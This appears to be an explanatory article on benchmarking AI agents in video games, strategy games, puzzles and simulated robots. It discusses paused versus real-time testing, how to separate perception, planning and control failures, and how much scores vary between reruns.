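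The winning score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness, but it doesn't show that the offline agent is better, because the contest uses a separate set of private games and its entrants could prepare their software for this kind of game and let it run code. The result does show that an agent can earn most of the possible score with far less computing power than a leading commercial model uses, provided that its makers can adapt the software to the task.

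ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent that scores 100%. Nobody has claimed the prize, although GPT-6.2 Astra has reached that score on the semi-private games while running on its provider's servers.

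## Paused games and games that keep running

ARC-AGI-3's games wait for each move, but most action games don't, so the tester has to choose whether to pause the game while the model works out its answer. With pausing, the score reflects the quality of the agent's decisions, but if the game keeps running, it also depends on whether the agent makes them in time.

### One jump in two tests

Suppose a character stands on a platform that gives way after 0.8 seconds. Pressing the jump key any time before then takes the character to safety. The model receives a screenshot from the start of the scene, takes 3 seconds to answer, and correctly answers "jump". The harness then presses the key for 0.2 seconds.

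| | Paused test | Running test |
|---|---|---|
| Platform gives way at | 0.8 seconds of game time | 0.8 seconds of game time |
| Jump key goes down at | 0 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Result | The character lands safely | The character fell 2.2 seconds earlier |
| Game time used | 0.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Actions used | 1 | 1 |

The model made the same decision in both tests, and the harness sent the same input. With a budget of 100 actions, the agent has 99 left in each, so the action count doesn't show that the answer came too late in the running test. A hundred such actions cover 20 seconds of game time in the paused test and 320 seconds in the running one.

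An automatic restart can hide the delay. If the level restarts the instant the character falls, the character dies at 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 seconds. The answer arrives at 3 seconds, 0.6 seconds into the fourth attempt, and the jump works. A tester who keeps the best result and counts only actions would record a success on the first action and leave out the three deaths.

A test can also slow the game down instead of pausing it or running it at full speed. At a quarter of normal speed, the platform lasts 3.2 seconds of real time and the agent jumps just in time. The fastest speed at which this agent can survive is 0.8/3, or about 27% of normal. That figure is more informative than a pass in the paused game and a failure at full speed, because it shows how much faster the agent would have to become.

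### GameWorld with and without the pause

By default, GameWorld pauses the game until the model replies, then runs it for the length of one action. Ouyang and colleagues chose to pause the game because a slower model would otherwise face a harder position by the time it acted. GameWorld also waits for loading screens and menus to pass before the first move and after every reset.

They also built a real-time variant, GameWorld-RT, which leaves out the pause. They tried it with two open models, both now out of date, using each of the benchmark's two interfaces:

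| Model and interface | Seconds per action, running | Success, paused | Success, running | Progress, paused | Progress, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, computer-use | 2.4 | 12.9% | 15.6% | 30.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, computer-use | 6.2 | 14.1% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, generalist | 3.4 | 12.4% | 15.6% | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, generalist | 6.4 | 13.5% | 16.8% | 30.8% | 34.0% |

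Every score was higher when the game ran in real time than when it paused. The platform example would suggest the opposite, but the difference probably isn't noise. The real-time success rates are about 3 points higher, and when Ouyang and colleagues ran the paused benchmark ten times with the same four pairings, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.4 points.

Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly, because the same 100 actions cover more game time when the game keeps running. At 6.2 seconds per action, the larger model's computer-use agent had up to 620 seconds of play on each task, compared with the usual 20 to 50 in the paused version. Some of GameWorld's characters run forward by themselves, so an agent with more time may progress without making good decisions, and it may also have more chances to get lucky.

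The same problem affects the comparison between the two models. The larger one was much slower but scored slightly higher, and Ouyang and colleagues conclude that faster reactions alone don't solve the benchmark. They may be right, but the action budget gave the slower model an advantage by letting it play for longer. With the computer-use interface, the smaller model's 100 actions lasted about 240 seconds. If the tester had stopped both agents at that point, the larger model would have had time for only 38 actions. A test in which the game keeps running therefore needs a limit on game time.

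A harness that works well in a paused test may also be a poor choice for a running one. In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues let the larger model see its last two rounds of play. With the generalist interface, this raised progress from 30.0% to 30.6% and the time per step from 5.5 to 8.6 seconds. That small gain is worth having in a paused game, but in a running game an obstacle would have about three more seconds to reach the player. With the computer-use interface, the memory took more than five seconds per step and progress fell.

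### VideoGameBench and its paused version

*VideoGameBench* (May 2025) let its games run while the models chose their actions. By the time a model replied, the scene had often changed so much that the action no longer made sense. Sending several past frames made the delay worse because the model had more to process.

The benchmark therefore came with a paused version, VideoGameBench Lite, which covers six of the games. When a game is paused, a single image doesn't show which way anything is moving. The Lite agents received five frames taken a tenth of a second apart in the MS-DOS games, but only the latest frame in the Game Boy games.

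Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose 0.48% was the best score on the full benchmark, reached 1.6% on Lite, which pauses the game. The difference may come from the choice of games rather than the pause, since the full test set has ten games and only three of them are in Lite. If each score is an average over its test games, the totals are 10 × 0.48 = 4.8 and 3 × 1.6 = 4.8. Both would then amount to 4.8% of one game and nothing in any other, which fits the report that Gemini reached a single checkpoint in the full version. If so, pausing did not improve Gemini's score, and delay was not its main limitation.

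These scores are history, now that an agent has finished Portal. More recent evidence on thinking under time pressure comes from a strategy game.

### Brood War, where the opponent doesn't wait

In StarCraft: Brood War, two players gather resources, build armies and attack each other, all at the same time. Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, reports 171 matches between AI agents. That is the number needed for 19 agents to play each other once, with 18 matches each. These are eight of them, counting each effort setting as a separate agent:

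| Model and reasoning effort | Wins out of 18 | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, extra-high | 18 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Astra, medium | 16 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Claude Fable | 15 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| Astra, low | 14 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | 11 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 9 | 23.8 | $0.42 |

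According to Swerdlow, older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. Newer models were much more aware that the game kept running while they thought, but sometimes made the same mistake. Swerdlow suggests this may be why some lower-effort settings did better.

The results support that explanation only weakly. GPT-5.6 Sol won more often at low and medium effort than at extra-high, but by only one or two games out of 18, which could easily be chance. Astra, by contrast, won every game at extra-high effort, when it acted about once every five seconds, and lost four at low effort, when it acted twice as often. For Astra, the benefit of better decisions seems to have outweighed the disadvantage of acting less often.

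A high action rate does not win games by itself. Luna acted nearly twice as often as Fable but won nine games to Fable's fifteen. Astra and Sol also both cost less to run when they thought more per move. An agent that answers quickly sends more requests in the same time, which probably explains much of the difference in cost, although the length of the games matters too.

The effect of leaving the game running is clearest when an agent harasses its opponent with a single worker. OpenAI's models, playing through Codex, often sent one across the map to the enemy base. One worker does little damage, but opposing agents often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond and did nothing else in the meantime. The tactic would have been nearly useless if the game had paused for each reply, because the defender could have thought for as long as it liked and then carried on building.

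Codex also tried to do several things at once by creating separate subagents for the economy, army production and fighting. This is a sensible approach to a game that keeps running, but the subagents hardly communicated. The fighting subagent had no information about the others' plans for a larger army and sent each new unit straight into battle. Codex timed its attacks much better in games where Swerdlow helped direct it, so its poor timing was due more to weak coordination than to lack of speed.

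An agent can also be slow for reasons other than long thinking. In one 43-minute match, Grok 4.6 at extra-high effort sent six batches of commands and never produced a fighting unit. Its log contains 11,138 tokens of reasoning, which would take under four minutes to generate at 50 tokens per second, an assumed but ordinary speed. Swerdlow describes such games as failures to keep observing and acting, which fits this estimate better than slow reasoning does.

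None of the agents played above beginner level. Swerdlow thinks a human beginner using a simple early attack would have beaten them all. The win rates therefore rank agents against each other, and Astra's 18 wins don't show that it plays Brood War well.

### Robots and reaction time

Researchers who let language models control robots face the same choice. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models on simulated robots, including a four-legged one and a humanoid. They estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands per second. A model that answers without extended reasoning managed only one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so it would have to be at least 200 times faster.

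They therefore paused the simulator between replies whenever a model controlled the joints directly. They describe the result as an estimate of how well a model could do at best if speed were no obstacle. Even with the pauses, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Pausing matters less for a robot arm fixed to a table, because the arm doesn't fall over while the model thinks. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks when it controlled such an arm directly. All of these models date from July 2026 or earlier.

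A model can also avoid the delay by writing a program that reacts for it. When Berman and colleagues let models write the four-legged robot's controller in Python, several kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test required. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 were almost as good at this as the best Claude models, but far behind when driving the motors themselves. The model does its slow thinking before the robot moves, and the program can then send commands at whatever rate the robot needs.

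The models in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) could prepare in a similar way. This November test gives them control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. There are ten tasks:

- playing a melody on a toy piano, making a winning chess move and adding a number on an abacus
- putting a box on a shelf, a dish in a dishwasher and laundry in a washing machine
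- fitting a part onto a cart, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants
- walking to a goal without moving the packages along the way

For each task, the model gets five practice episodes, then plays ten scored episodes in new rooms with different details, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra had perfect scores on the piano, abacus and cart tasks. With partial credit, its overall score was 71.0, so its 39 failed episodes earned about 26% credit on average.

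Every model completed the walking task every time, but all of them lacked some other skills. In 90 attempts at the dishwasher task, they got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any items into the washing machine.

How well these results measure reaction speed depends on whether the simulation pauses while the model thinks, and on whether separate software keeps the robot upright. Pausing matters little for many of the tasks, because chess pieces and abacus beads stay where they are. It matters more for the coffee task, where the robot must get at least 150 millilitres through the dripper and spill no more than 5%. In a running simulation, the water would keep flowing while the model decided when to stop. The 61 successes are good evidence that Astra can work out a movement and carry it out accurately, but weaker evidence that it can respond to something unexpected within a second.

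### Which claims about control each test supports

A paused test covers only part of timing control. The agent doesn't have to answer quickly, but it still has to judge how far a moving block will travel before the key goes down, or how often to wait before jumping. Paused GameWorld agents made much less progress on simple timing games such as Breakout and Stack, which need little planning, than on games of fast reactions or symbolic strategy. A good paused score is therefore evidence that an agent can choose and time an input with no limit on how long it takes to decide, but not that it can play the game at normal speed.

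A low score in a paused game is often more informative than one in a running game, because slow replies can't be the cause. If the humanoid fails to stand up in a paused simulation, a faster version of the same model would fail too.

Success in a running game supports the stronger claim that the agent can control the game as people play it. That claim applies to the whole system, including the effort setting, the provider's servers and the connection. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay between a model's commands to both slow thinking and limited internet speeds. The same model could therefore do worse when the servers or network are busy. If the agent wrote a program to react to the game, success is also weak evidence of how quickly the model itself responds.

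An agent can fail in a running game for many reasons, so we can conclude little from failure alone. The best way to find the cause is to test the same agent on the same task in both the paused and running versions, with the same limit on game time, and to record the delay before each action as well as the number of deaths. An agent that succeeds only when the game pauses is too slow. An agent that does better in the running version, as GameWorld's did, has probably benefited from something other than its decisions, such as extra time to play. For the character on the platform, the two tests would show that the agent correctly chooses to jump but does so 2.2 seconds too late.

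## Separating failures of planning from failures of perception and control

If an agent playing Corridor stands at the locked door without the key until its budget runs out, its score is low whatever the cause. It may not have seen the key on square 0, which would be a failure of perception. It may have seen the key but decided to explore the door first, which would be a failure of planning. It may have meant to go left but pressed right, which would be a failure of control. Or it may have wasted the key on the cupboard and then forgotten doing so.

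One way to find the cause of a failure is to read the agent's stated reasoning. Ouyang and colleagues used this method to sort GameWorld failures into four types: perception, fine-grained action, instruction-following and long-term memory. The types overlap. A mistimed jump counts as a fine-grained action failure, but so does a wrong move by an agent that hasn't grasped how the game works. It can be more decisive to change one part of the task, for example by telling the agent exactly where the key is, and check whether the score rises.

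When a tester replaces one part of an agent with a perfect version, the rise in success rate doesn't measure how much of the failure that part caused. Suppose an agent reads the screen correctly in half its runs and, independently, plans correctly in half. If it needs both to win, it wins 25% of the time. Perfect reading or perfect planning alone would raise that to 50%, and both together would raise it to 100%, so either fix adds 25 points if made first and 50 if made second. If the agent planned correctly only one time in ten, perfect reading would raise its success rate only from 5% to 10%, and a tester might wrongly conclude that reading hardly mattered.

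### LongPuzzleBench's games and dead ends

The most detailed experiments of this kind come from LongPuzzleBench. Its boards stand still between moves, so timing plays no part in them, and the tester can restore any position exactly. The six games work as follows:

| Game | What the player does | Can a move make the level unsolvable? |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt Unscrew | Moves screws into free holes until every board has dropped | Yes |
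| Nut and Bolt | Moves coloured nuts between bolts until each bolt in use is full and has one colour | Yes |
| Rush Hour | Slides vehicles along their lanes to let a target vehicle out | No |
| Truck Escape | Chooses the order in which vehicles leave | No |
| Color Connect | Joins matching pairs with paths that don't overlap | No |
| Maze Paint | Slides a ball until it has covered every open cell | No |

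In Bolt Unscrew, moving a screw without freeing a board fills one of a few free holes, though freeing boards can open holes again. The level is lost if no hole is left. In Nut and Bolt, the scarce resource is empty space on the bolts. The games give no signal when a level can no longer be won. In Nut and Bolt, the person who played the benchmark typically undid or restarted only after making five moves on a lost board, counting the move that lost it.

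Zhang and colleagues ran four diagnostic studies, mostly with GPT-5.6-Sol and with smaller repeats on GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna. In these studies, the harness kept at most 12 recent turns and four images, plus summaries of earlier turns. The agents in the main results kept their full history until it filled the context window. The studies are therefore better evidence about these three models with limited memory than about agents in general.

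### Which moves lose the board

The first study compares the agent's moves with a known solution. On the first hard level of Bolt Unscrew, GPT-5.6-Sol stays even with the solution for three moves, after which both have two holes left. The solution then releases three more boards, which opens a hole, whereas the agent fills both holes and gets stuck. The agent follows this path in 10 of 12 retries.

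Across all the retries, agents made 73 moves with one free hole left, and 55 of these (75%) ended the level at once. Whether this reflects poor judgement depends on how many of the legal moves in those positions were fatal. If most were, a player choosing at random would do about as badly.

Maze Paint has no dead ends, so Zhang and colleagues looked at wasted moves in that game. Late in a level, the ball often has to cross painted cells to reach the last unpainted ones. In attempts the agent went on to solve, 50% of moves in the last fifth of the board painted something new, and 6% returned to an exact earlier position. In unsolved attempts, the figures were 15% and 30%. Zhang and colleagues caution that they did not match the solved and unsolved attempts for difficulty. Harder levels may produce both more failures and more returns to earlier positions.

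They also tested directly whether one bad move matters. From three Maze Paint positions, they made either a bad move or a move on a shortest solution, then let the agent continue. Each of the three models played each position three times after each type of move, for 27 pairs of runs. The agents finished the level in 3 of 27 runs with one type of move and 4 of 27 with the other. Replacing the bad move with a good one made almost no difference, probably because the agent had many more chances to go wrong.

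The same records suggest that some models also had trouble reading the maze or controlling the ball. The game rejected 412 of GPT-5.6-Luna's 863 attempted swipes, or 48%. The rate was 33% for GPT-5.6-Terra, 4% for GPT-5.6-Sol and zero for GPT-6-Astra. A preference for visible progress does not fully explain why an agent would often swipe in an impossible direction.

### Taking over a lost board

In the second study, GPT-5.6-Sol took over 24 Bolt Unscrew boards that were already lost. It played each one under three conditions: with no hint, with a truthful statement that the board could not be completed by normal play and needed recovery, and with that statement plus the name of the restart button. It had five minutes each time. Recovery meant getting back to a playable board on the same level:

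| Information given | Restarted promptly | Recovered | Blamed a missed click |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| The board needs recovery | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| The same, plus the button's name | 22 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Without a hint, the agent usually attributed a rejected move to a missed click and tried another target. That is a sensible guess in most software. The third condition shows that the agent could already find and use the restart button, so control was not the problem. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agent 12 boards that could still be solved. The agent never restarted any of them, whether or not it was truthfully told that the board was solvable, so it wasn't restarting whenever it received a message.

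However, the hint states both that normal play has failed and that recovery is required. An agent might follow the second part without understanding the first. A purely factual message, such as "no free holes remain", would better test whether the agent can draw the conclusion itself.

In the repeat with three models, GPT-5.6-Terra recovered from five of six lost Bolt Unscrew boards without a hint, while GPT-5.6-Sol recovered from two and GPT-5.6-Luna from none. With the hint, Terra recovered from all six and the other two models from five each. Some models in this family are therefore much worse than others at noticing a dead end.

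In Nut and Bolt, no model recovered in any of 27 trials, even with the restart button named. In the main evaluation, however, agents undid a move or restarted in 80 of the 83 attempts at that game that reached a dead end, so the failure can't be a general inability. The main evaluation's runs lasted up to an hour and included stronger models, while the trials were short and used a smaller harness memory, which may account for part of the difference.

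### Retrying with a memory of the failure

The third study tests whether an agent learns from a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues took 24 boards that GPT-5.6-Sol had lost, restarted each level, and had the agent retry it three times, once with no record of the failed attempt, once with its ordinary history, and once with a structured summary it had written of what went wrong. None of the 72 retries completed the level, nor did any of the 54 retries in a repeat with all three models.

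In that repeat, agents without the history returned to the original dead end in 12 of 18 retries, compared with 16 for those with the ordinary history and 15 for those with the summary. The samples are too small to show that memory did harm, but it didn't help the agents avoid the dead end.

The agent's summaries help explain why. In all 24 from the main comparison, it blamed a failed action or a missing observation. It never noted that the holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and in 15 summaries it said the next attempt should continue with the old one.

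The agent's bad accounts of its failures were partly due to the saved history, which often ended before the final position, so the agent could not always see that it had lost. The study shows that a bad account of a failure is useless. To find out whether GPT-5.6-Sol can use a good one, a tester would have to write the correct lesson and give it to the model, for instance that the last attempt failed because every hole was full.

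The five-minute limit also makes zero completions hard to interpret. In the study of lost boards, which had the same limit, the longest run contained 24 actions. The known solution to the first hard level has 16 moves, which probably take 32 clicks, since each move requires selecting a screw and then placing it. At the pace of that longest run, even a perfect player would run out of time. The repeated dead ends are better evidence than the completion rate, because the agents reached many of them with minutes to spare.

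### Telling the agent the rules

Perhaps the agent plays badly because it hasn't worked out the rules. The fourth study gave GPT-5.6-Sol a card explaining each game's controls and constraints, but no solutions. In half the sessions, separate software also opened the game and moved on to the next level, leaving only the puzzle moves to the agent. Between turns, the testers asked the agent to state the rules, and kept its answers out of its playing history. These are the averages over the 16 tasks:

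| Who handles menus and levels | Rules stated correctly, without card → with card | Levels completed, without card → with card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 43% → 88% | 50% → 60% |
| Separate software | 52% → 81% | 63% → 65% |

The card improved the agent's knowledge of the rules far more than its play. The agent could state every rule at the end of 16 sessions, but it left levels unsolved in seven of them. In a repeat with three models and six tasks, the card raised completion by about nine points, though the effect varied widely between tasks. The software that handled the menus saved 19 to 29 model actions per session in that repeat, but completion was about two points lower with it, so navigating the menus was not what limited these agents.

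The card states that a screw needs an empty hole, but the agent must still read the board and plan far enough ahead to see, three moves in advance, that the last hole is about to fill. An agent that knows the rules and still fails may therefore have misread the board rather than planned badly.

*PokeGym* (2026) also sets its tasks at three levels of instruction. An agent that succeeds with detailed instructions but fails when given only the goal probably sees and acts well enough but has trouble working out the steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed this pattern in FlashAdventure's tea-shop game when it was given the subtasks one by one. If an agent fails even with detailed instructions, the cause is more likely to be perception or control.

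### Do agents neglect the options they leave open?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the four studies that agents judge a move by its visible progress and neglect the options it leaves. Their best evidence is how GPT-5.6-Sol played after a restart. When it recovered with a hint, it built a new dead end in 34 of 45 runs, and in 29 of those it removed boards first. An agent that valued a free hole as much as a fallen board would be less likely to build another dead end.

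The fatal moves are more ambiguous. In 28 of the 55, the agent's stated reason was that the move would release a board. Releasing one might have reopened a hole. In these cases the agent did look ahead, but it predicted the result wrongly. It may have misread which screws held the board, or misjudged what would happen when one of them came out.

The results with code also suggest that reading the board may account for more of the difficulty than Zhang and colleagues conclude. A search program can reject moves that make visible progress but lead to dead ends, so an agent that can describe the board correctly in code should be able to avoid them. Yet on the hard version of Bolt Unscrew, GPT-5.6-Sol completed two of eight levels without code and only one with it. Zhang and colleagues report that agents wrote search programs for Maze Paint, Nut and Bolt and Color Connect, but don't mention any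 for Bolt Unscrew, where overlapping boards and screws are harder to turn into data than a grid of cells.

None of the studies has given the agent an exact list of which screws hold which boards while changing nothing else. If the agent still filled the last hole with that list, poor planning would be the best explanation. For now, the studies support only the narrower claim that the GPT-5.6 models often failed to foresee when they would run out of holes, and didn't correct this after a restart. GPT-6-Astra seems to share some of this weakness, since it completed only three of the eight hard Bolt Unscrew levels without code. But it solved every other level in the benchmark, including all those in Nut and Bolt, so the problem now looks confined to certain kinds of puzzle.

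### Does perception govern ARC-AGI-3?

A November paper reaches almost the opposite conclusion about a different benchmark. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that perception, and not planning, governs how well agents play ARC-AGI-3. The central test used Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of ls20, a game in which the player moves through a maze. Only the description of the screen was meant to change:

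| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The 64-by-64 grid as numbers | 200 to 300, without finishing |
| An image of the same screen | 12 to 24 |
| The image plus a description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, plus the ability to run Python | 6 |

These differences are very large, and a maze is plausibly harder to follow as 4,096 numbers than as a picture, but each version ran only once, on one level of one game. The last row also adds a planning tool, so it doesn't test perception alone.

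A second test used a harder level of ls20. Given only screenshots, the model used its whole action budget on objects that did nothing, but it finished in six actions after a briefing that explained what each object was for and how the mechanics worked. The briefing therefore corrected the model's knowledge of the rules as well as its reading of the screen, but Banwait takes the result as proof that the model could plan all along.

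The paper's main term, *perceptual misinduction*, has the same ambiguity. It is defined as "a wrong belief about what an object is or does". A player may be able to see what an object is, but usually has to try it to find out what it does. Banwait's own software had more difficulty learning the rules than reading the screen. It recovered the exact grid from a screenshot in all 23 games set aside for testing. Its guesses from a single frame about what things were for were much less accurate: it identified the player's character in 6 of 14 keyboard games and the move counter in 10 of 20, and only 7 of the 29 objects it marked as clickable handles responded.

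The larger runs don't settle the matter either. An agent called Sarbloh, built on an open model, cleared 143 levels and scored 59.4% on the public games without the software's briefing. In a second run with the briefing, it cleared 138 levels and scored 63.5%. The second run was shorter and had other changes, and Banwait calls the comparison only suggestive. In the first run, 72% of the lost points came from levels the agent never finished or never reached. Based on the agent's records, the paper attributes these losses to misperception, but bad plans would also leave levels unfinished.

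Sarbloh's progress in the Kaggle contest also had several causes. Its score on the hidden games first rose from at most 0.27 to 10.98 through faster serving, a better way to send moves and longer-lasting notes. It then reached 16.53 with a version that had the full perception software but also changed the agent's memory.

When the Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to nearly full marks on a variant of tr87, the ARC Prize Foundation concluded that reading individual frames wasn't what had limited the model. Unless the harness did some of the reading, the result is good evidence that the model had all the visual ability tr87 required. But it doesn't rule out perception as the obstacle on bp35, where the same harness achieved nothing.

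### Images, text and memory

The best evidence on this dispute comes from Han and colleagues, because they tested all 25 public games and changed the harness step by step. They started from the official harness, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33:

| Change, added to all those above it | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Images in place of number grids | 47.32 |
| Looser limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with summaries when it gets too long | 65.82 |
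| Two files of notes, with advice on how to use them | 70.05 |
| Every past frame kept, with a tool to look at it again and zoom in | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.00 |

The first step seems to confirm Banwait's argument, since replacing number grids with images in the basic harness added 34 points. But when Han and colleagues put the grids back into the finished harness, the agent did about as well as with images, using slightly more actions. So the models can read the numbers if they have enough help with everything else.

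A likely reason is that the switch to images also affected memory. One grid takes up about 4,000 tokens and one image about 308. The official harness discards old messages when the record gets too long, so smaller frames may have let the model keep more of the game in memory. OpenAI's test of the official harness supports this explanation. It kept the number grids and changed only what the model remembered, and the same model's score nearly tripled. Switching to images and improving memory each made up much of the same shortfall in score.

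The tool for looking at old frames also mixes perception and memory, because it lets the model check a detail it missed and recover a room it can no longer see. Han and colleagues partly separated these with 39 questions about single pictures, such as tracing a path through a maze or following a tangled line, which required no memory of earlier frames and no moves. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41.0% correctly with a basic harness and 63.2% when it could zoom in and read individual pixels. Even with these tools, perception of intricate images was still a weakness for this model.

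The findings on planning and perception therefore conflict much less than the paper titles suggest. The most striking failure Banwait reports came from a model reading raw numbers, while LongPuzzleBench always shows screenshots. The games also require different skills. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover what the objects do, and in Banwait's example the model needed a plan of only six moves once it had this information. In Bolt Unscrew, a few sentences can explain the rules, but an early move can ruin the level several moves later. These differences probably explain why a briefing solved the first problem and a rule card barely helped with the second.

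The evidence doesn't support the claim that perception alone determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. If perception alone did, the number grids should have remained a serious obstacle in Han and colleagues' full harness.

### Raw controls and named moves

GameWorld's two interfaces, raw controls and named moves, offer a way to test control. Five models played the whole benchmark both ways in April 2026:

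| Model | Progress, raw controls | Progress, named moves | Success, raw controls | Success, named moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 39.3% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Seed-1.8 | 39.8% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6% | 35.4% | 15.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 30.8% | 14.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 30.6% | 12.9% | 12.4% |

Named moves made little difference to average progress. The largest gap was 1.8 points, and when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the benchmark ten times with the last two models, progress had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.1 points. The effect was larger in some types of game. On puzzles, named moves raised Claude's progress from 43.8% to 51.5% but lowered Seed-1.8's from 52.0% to 48.7%.

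The comparison tests only the translation of a decision into keys or screen positions, which these models could apparently manage about as well as the rest of the game. It does not show that control hardly matters. A named move such as `jump_right` saves the agent from choosing keys, but the agent still has to call it at the right moment.

Invalid actions were rare for most models and lead to a similar conclusion. GLM-4.6V had an invalid-action rate of 8.3%, of which 7.6 percentage points were replies with no usable command and 0.7 were commands outside the permitted set. Qwen3-VL-30B's rate was 2.7% with named moves but below 0.1% with raw controls, so the problem was largely with format. A low rate doesn't show whether the agent pressed the right key, because walking into a pit is a valid action.

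To get a broader picture, Ouyang and colleagues sort the 34 games into five groups by the ability they think each one depends on most:

- basic control and timing, such as Breakout (3 games)
- fast reactions, such as Temple Run 2 (12 games)
- finding a way through a space, such as Pac-Man (11 games)
- symbolic reasoning, such as Minesweeper (5 games)
- coordination in open-ended settings, such as Monkey Mart, where the player runs a shop (3 games)

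Agents with either interface made the most progress in the symbolic and fast-reaction games and the least in the first and last groups. The low scores on basic timing suggest that control is a problem, even though named moves had little effect. But the groups contain different games with different targets. If the target in Breakout is simply harder to reach than the one in Minesweeper, the agent will look bad at timing. Each of the weakest groups has only three games, so one badly chosen target could affect the result substantially.

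These scores are also out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol has since outperformed GameWorld's novice human player with Han and colleagues' visual harness and raw controls. That harness gives the agent better access to what it has seen, and it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from perception and how much from a newer model.

### Switching parts of the harness on and off

Hu and colleagues built lmgame-Bench to make such comparisons routine. It covers six games, and the tester can separately switch harness modules for perception, memory and reasoning on or off. Testing all eight combinations matters because the modules can depend on one another.

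The agent from the start of this section reads correctly in half its runs and plans correctly in half. Suppose one module repairs its reading and another repairs its planning. The agent wins 25% of its runs with neither module, 50% with either one and 100% with both. The *interaction*, the extra effect of having both, is 100 − 50 − 50 + 25 = 25 points. A tester who tried only one module at a time would miss it. Zhang and colleagues calculated the same quantity for the rule card and the software that handles menus, and got an average of only 1 point. The interaction ranged from −40 to +40 points across models and tasks, so the average doesn't predict any single case well.

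Each module still changes several things at once. Adding memory makes the prompt longer, and a perception module may leave out a detail or point the agent toward an important one. Ouyang and colleagues note that switching lmgame-Bench's modules on and off shows how sensitive models are to their prompts. A gain from the memory module could therefore come from its wording as well as from the information it stores. Testers can check this by adding a module of the same length with no useful content. Zhang and colleagues took a similar precaution by giving the agent's own summary the same amount of space as the ordinary history.

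The table lists the main interventions and the causes that each one can and can't separate:

| Intervention | What it can isolate | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Images in place of number grids | The effect of the input format | Reading the screen and how much history fits in memory |
| An exact description of the objects on screen | Errors in reading the screen | Perception and knowledge of the rules, if the description also says what things do |
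| Named moves in place of raw controls | Turning a decision into keys or screen positions | Choosing the right move and timing it |
| One better move from a saved position | The cost of that one move | Every later error in planning, reading or control |
| A message that the board is lost | Noticing a dead end | Understanding the message and obeying it, if it also calls for recovery |
| Keeping, erasing or summarising a failed attempt | Whether the agent benefits from the record it has | A poor lesson and a failure to use a good one |
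| Stating the rules | Discovering the rules | Planning with them and reading the board |
| Software that handles menus and levels | Finding the way around the program | Everything that happens within a puzzle |
| Switching harness modules in all combinations | The effect of each module and how the modules interact | A module's function and the wording or length it adds to the prompt |

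## Repeated runs, leaked games and exploits

A published result can mislead even when the tester has settled what counts as an action, how many the agent gets and how to score them. The agent may have been lucky, or the tester may have kept only its best runs. The game may have been in the model's training data, or the agent may have reached the goal through an exploit.

### How much a score moves by itself

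Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can play the same level differently each time. Ouyang and colleagues measured the effect by running all of GameWorld ten times with two open models. The table gives the average of the ten runs and their standard deviation:

| Model and interface | Success rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, computer-use | 12.7% ± 1.2 | 30.9% ± 1.1 |
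| Qwen3-VL-30B, generalist | 12.5% ± 1.3 | 30.7% ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, computer-use | 13.8% ± 0.7 | 30.4% ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, generalist | 13.6% ± 1.4 | 30.1% ± 0.5 |

A standard deviation of 1.3 points is about two of the 170 tasks. If a tester runs an agent with this standard deviation twice, the two success rates will differ by more than 3.6 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.3) about one time in 20. The five best generalist agents in the main results had success rates between 18.8% and 21.2%, and the top two were one task apart. If their success rates vary as much as those of the Qwen models, a single run of each can't rank them. Ouyang and colleagues warn against giving much weight to small differences without reruns.

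The standard deviation across the ten reruns is about half the roughly 2.5 points expected if every task had the same 12.5% chance of success, because the agents nearly always pass some tasks and nearly always fail others. Much of the variation comes from a few games, including Hextris, Cubefield and Wordle. The reruns therefore show how closely another run on the same tasks would match, but an agent's score on 170 different tasks could differ by more.

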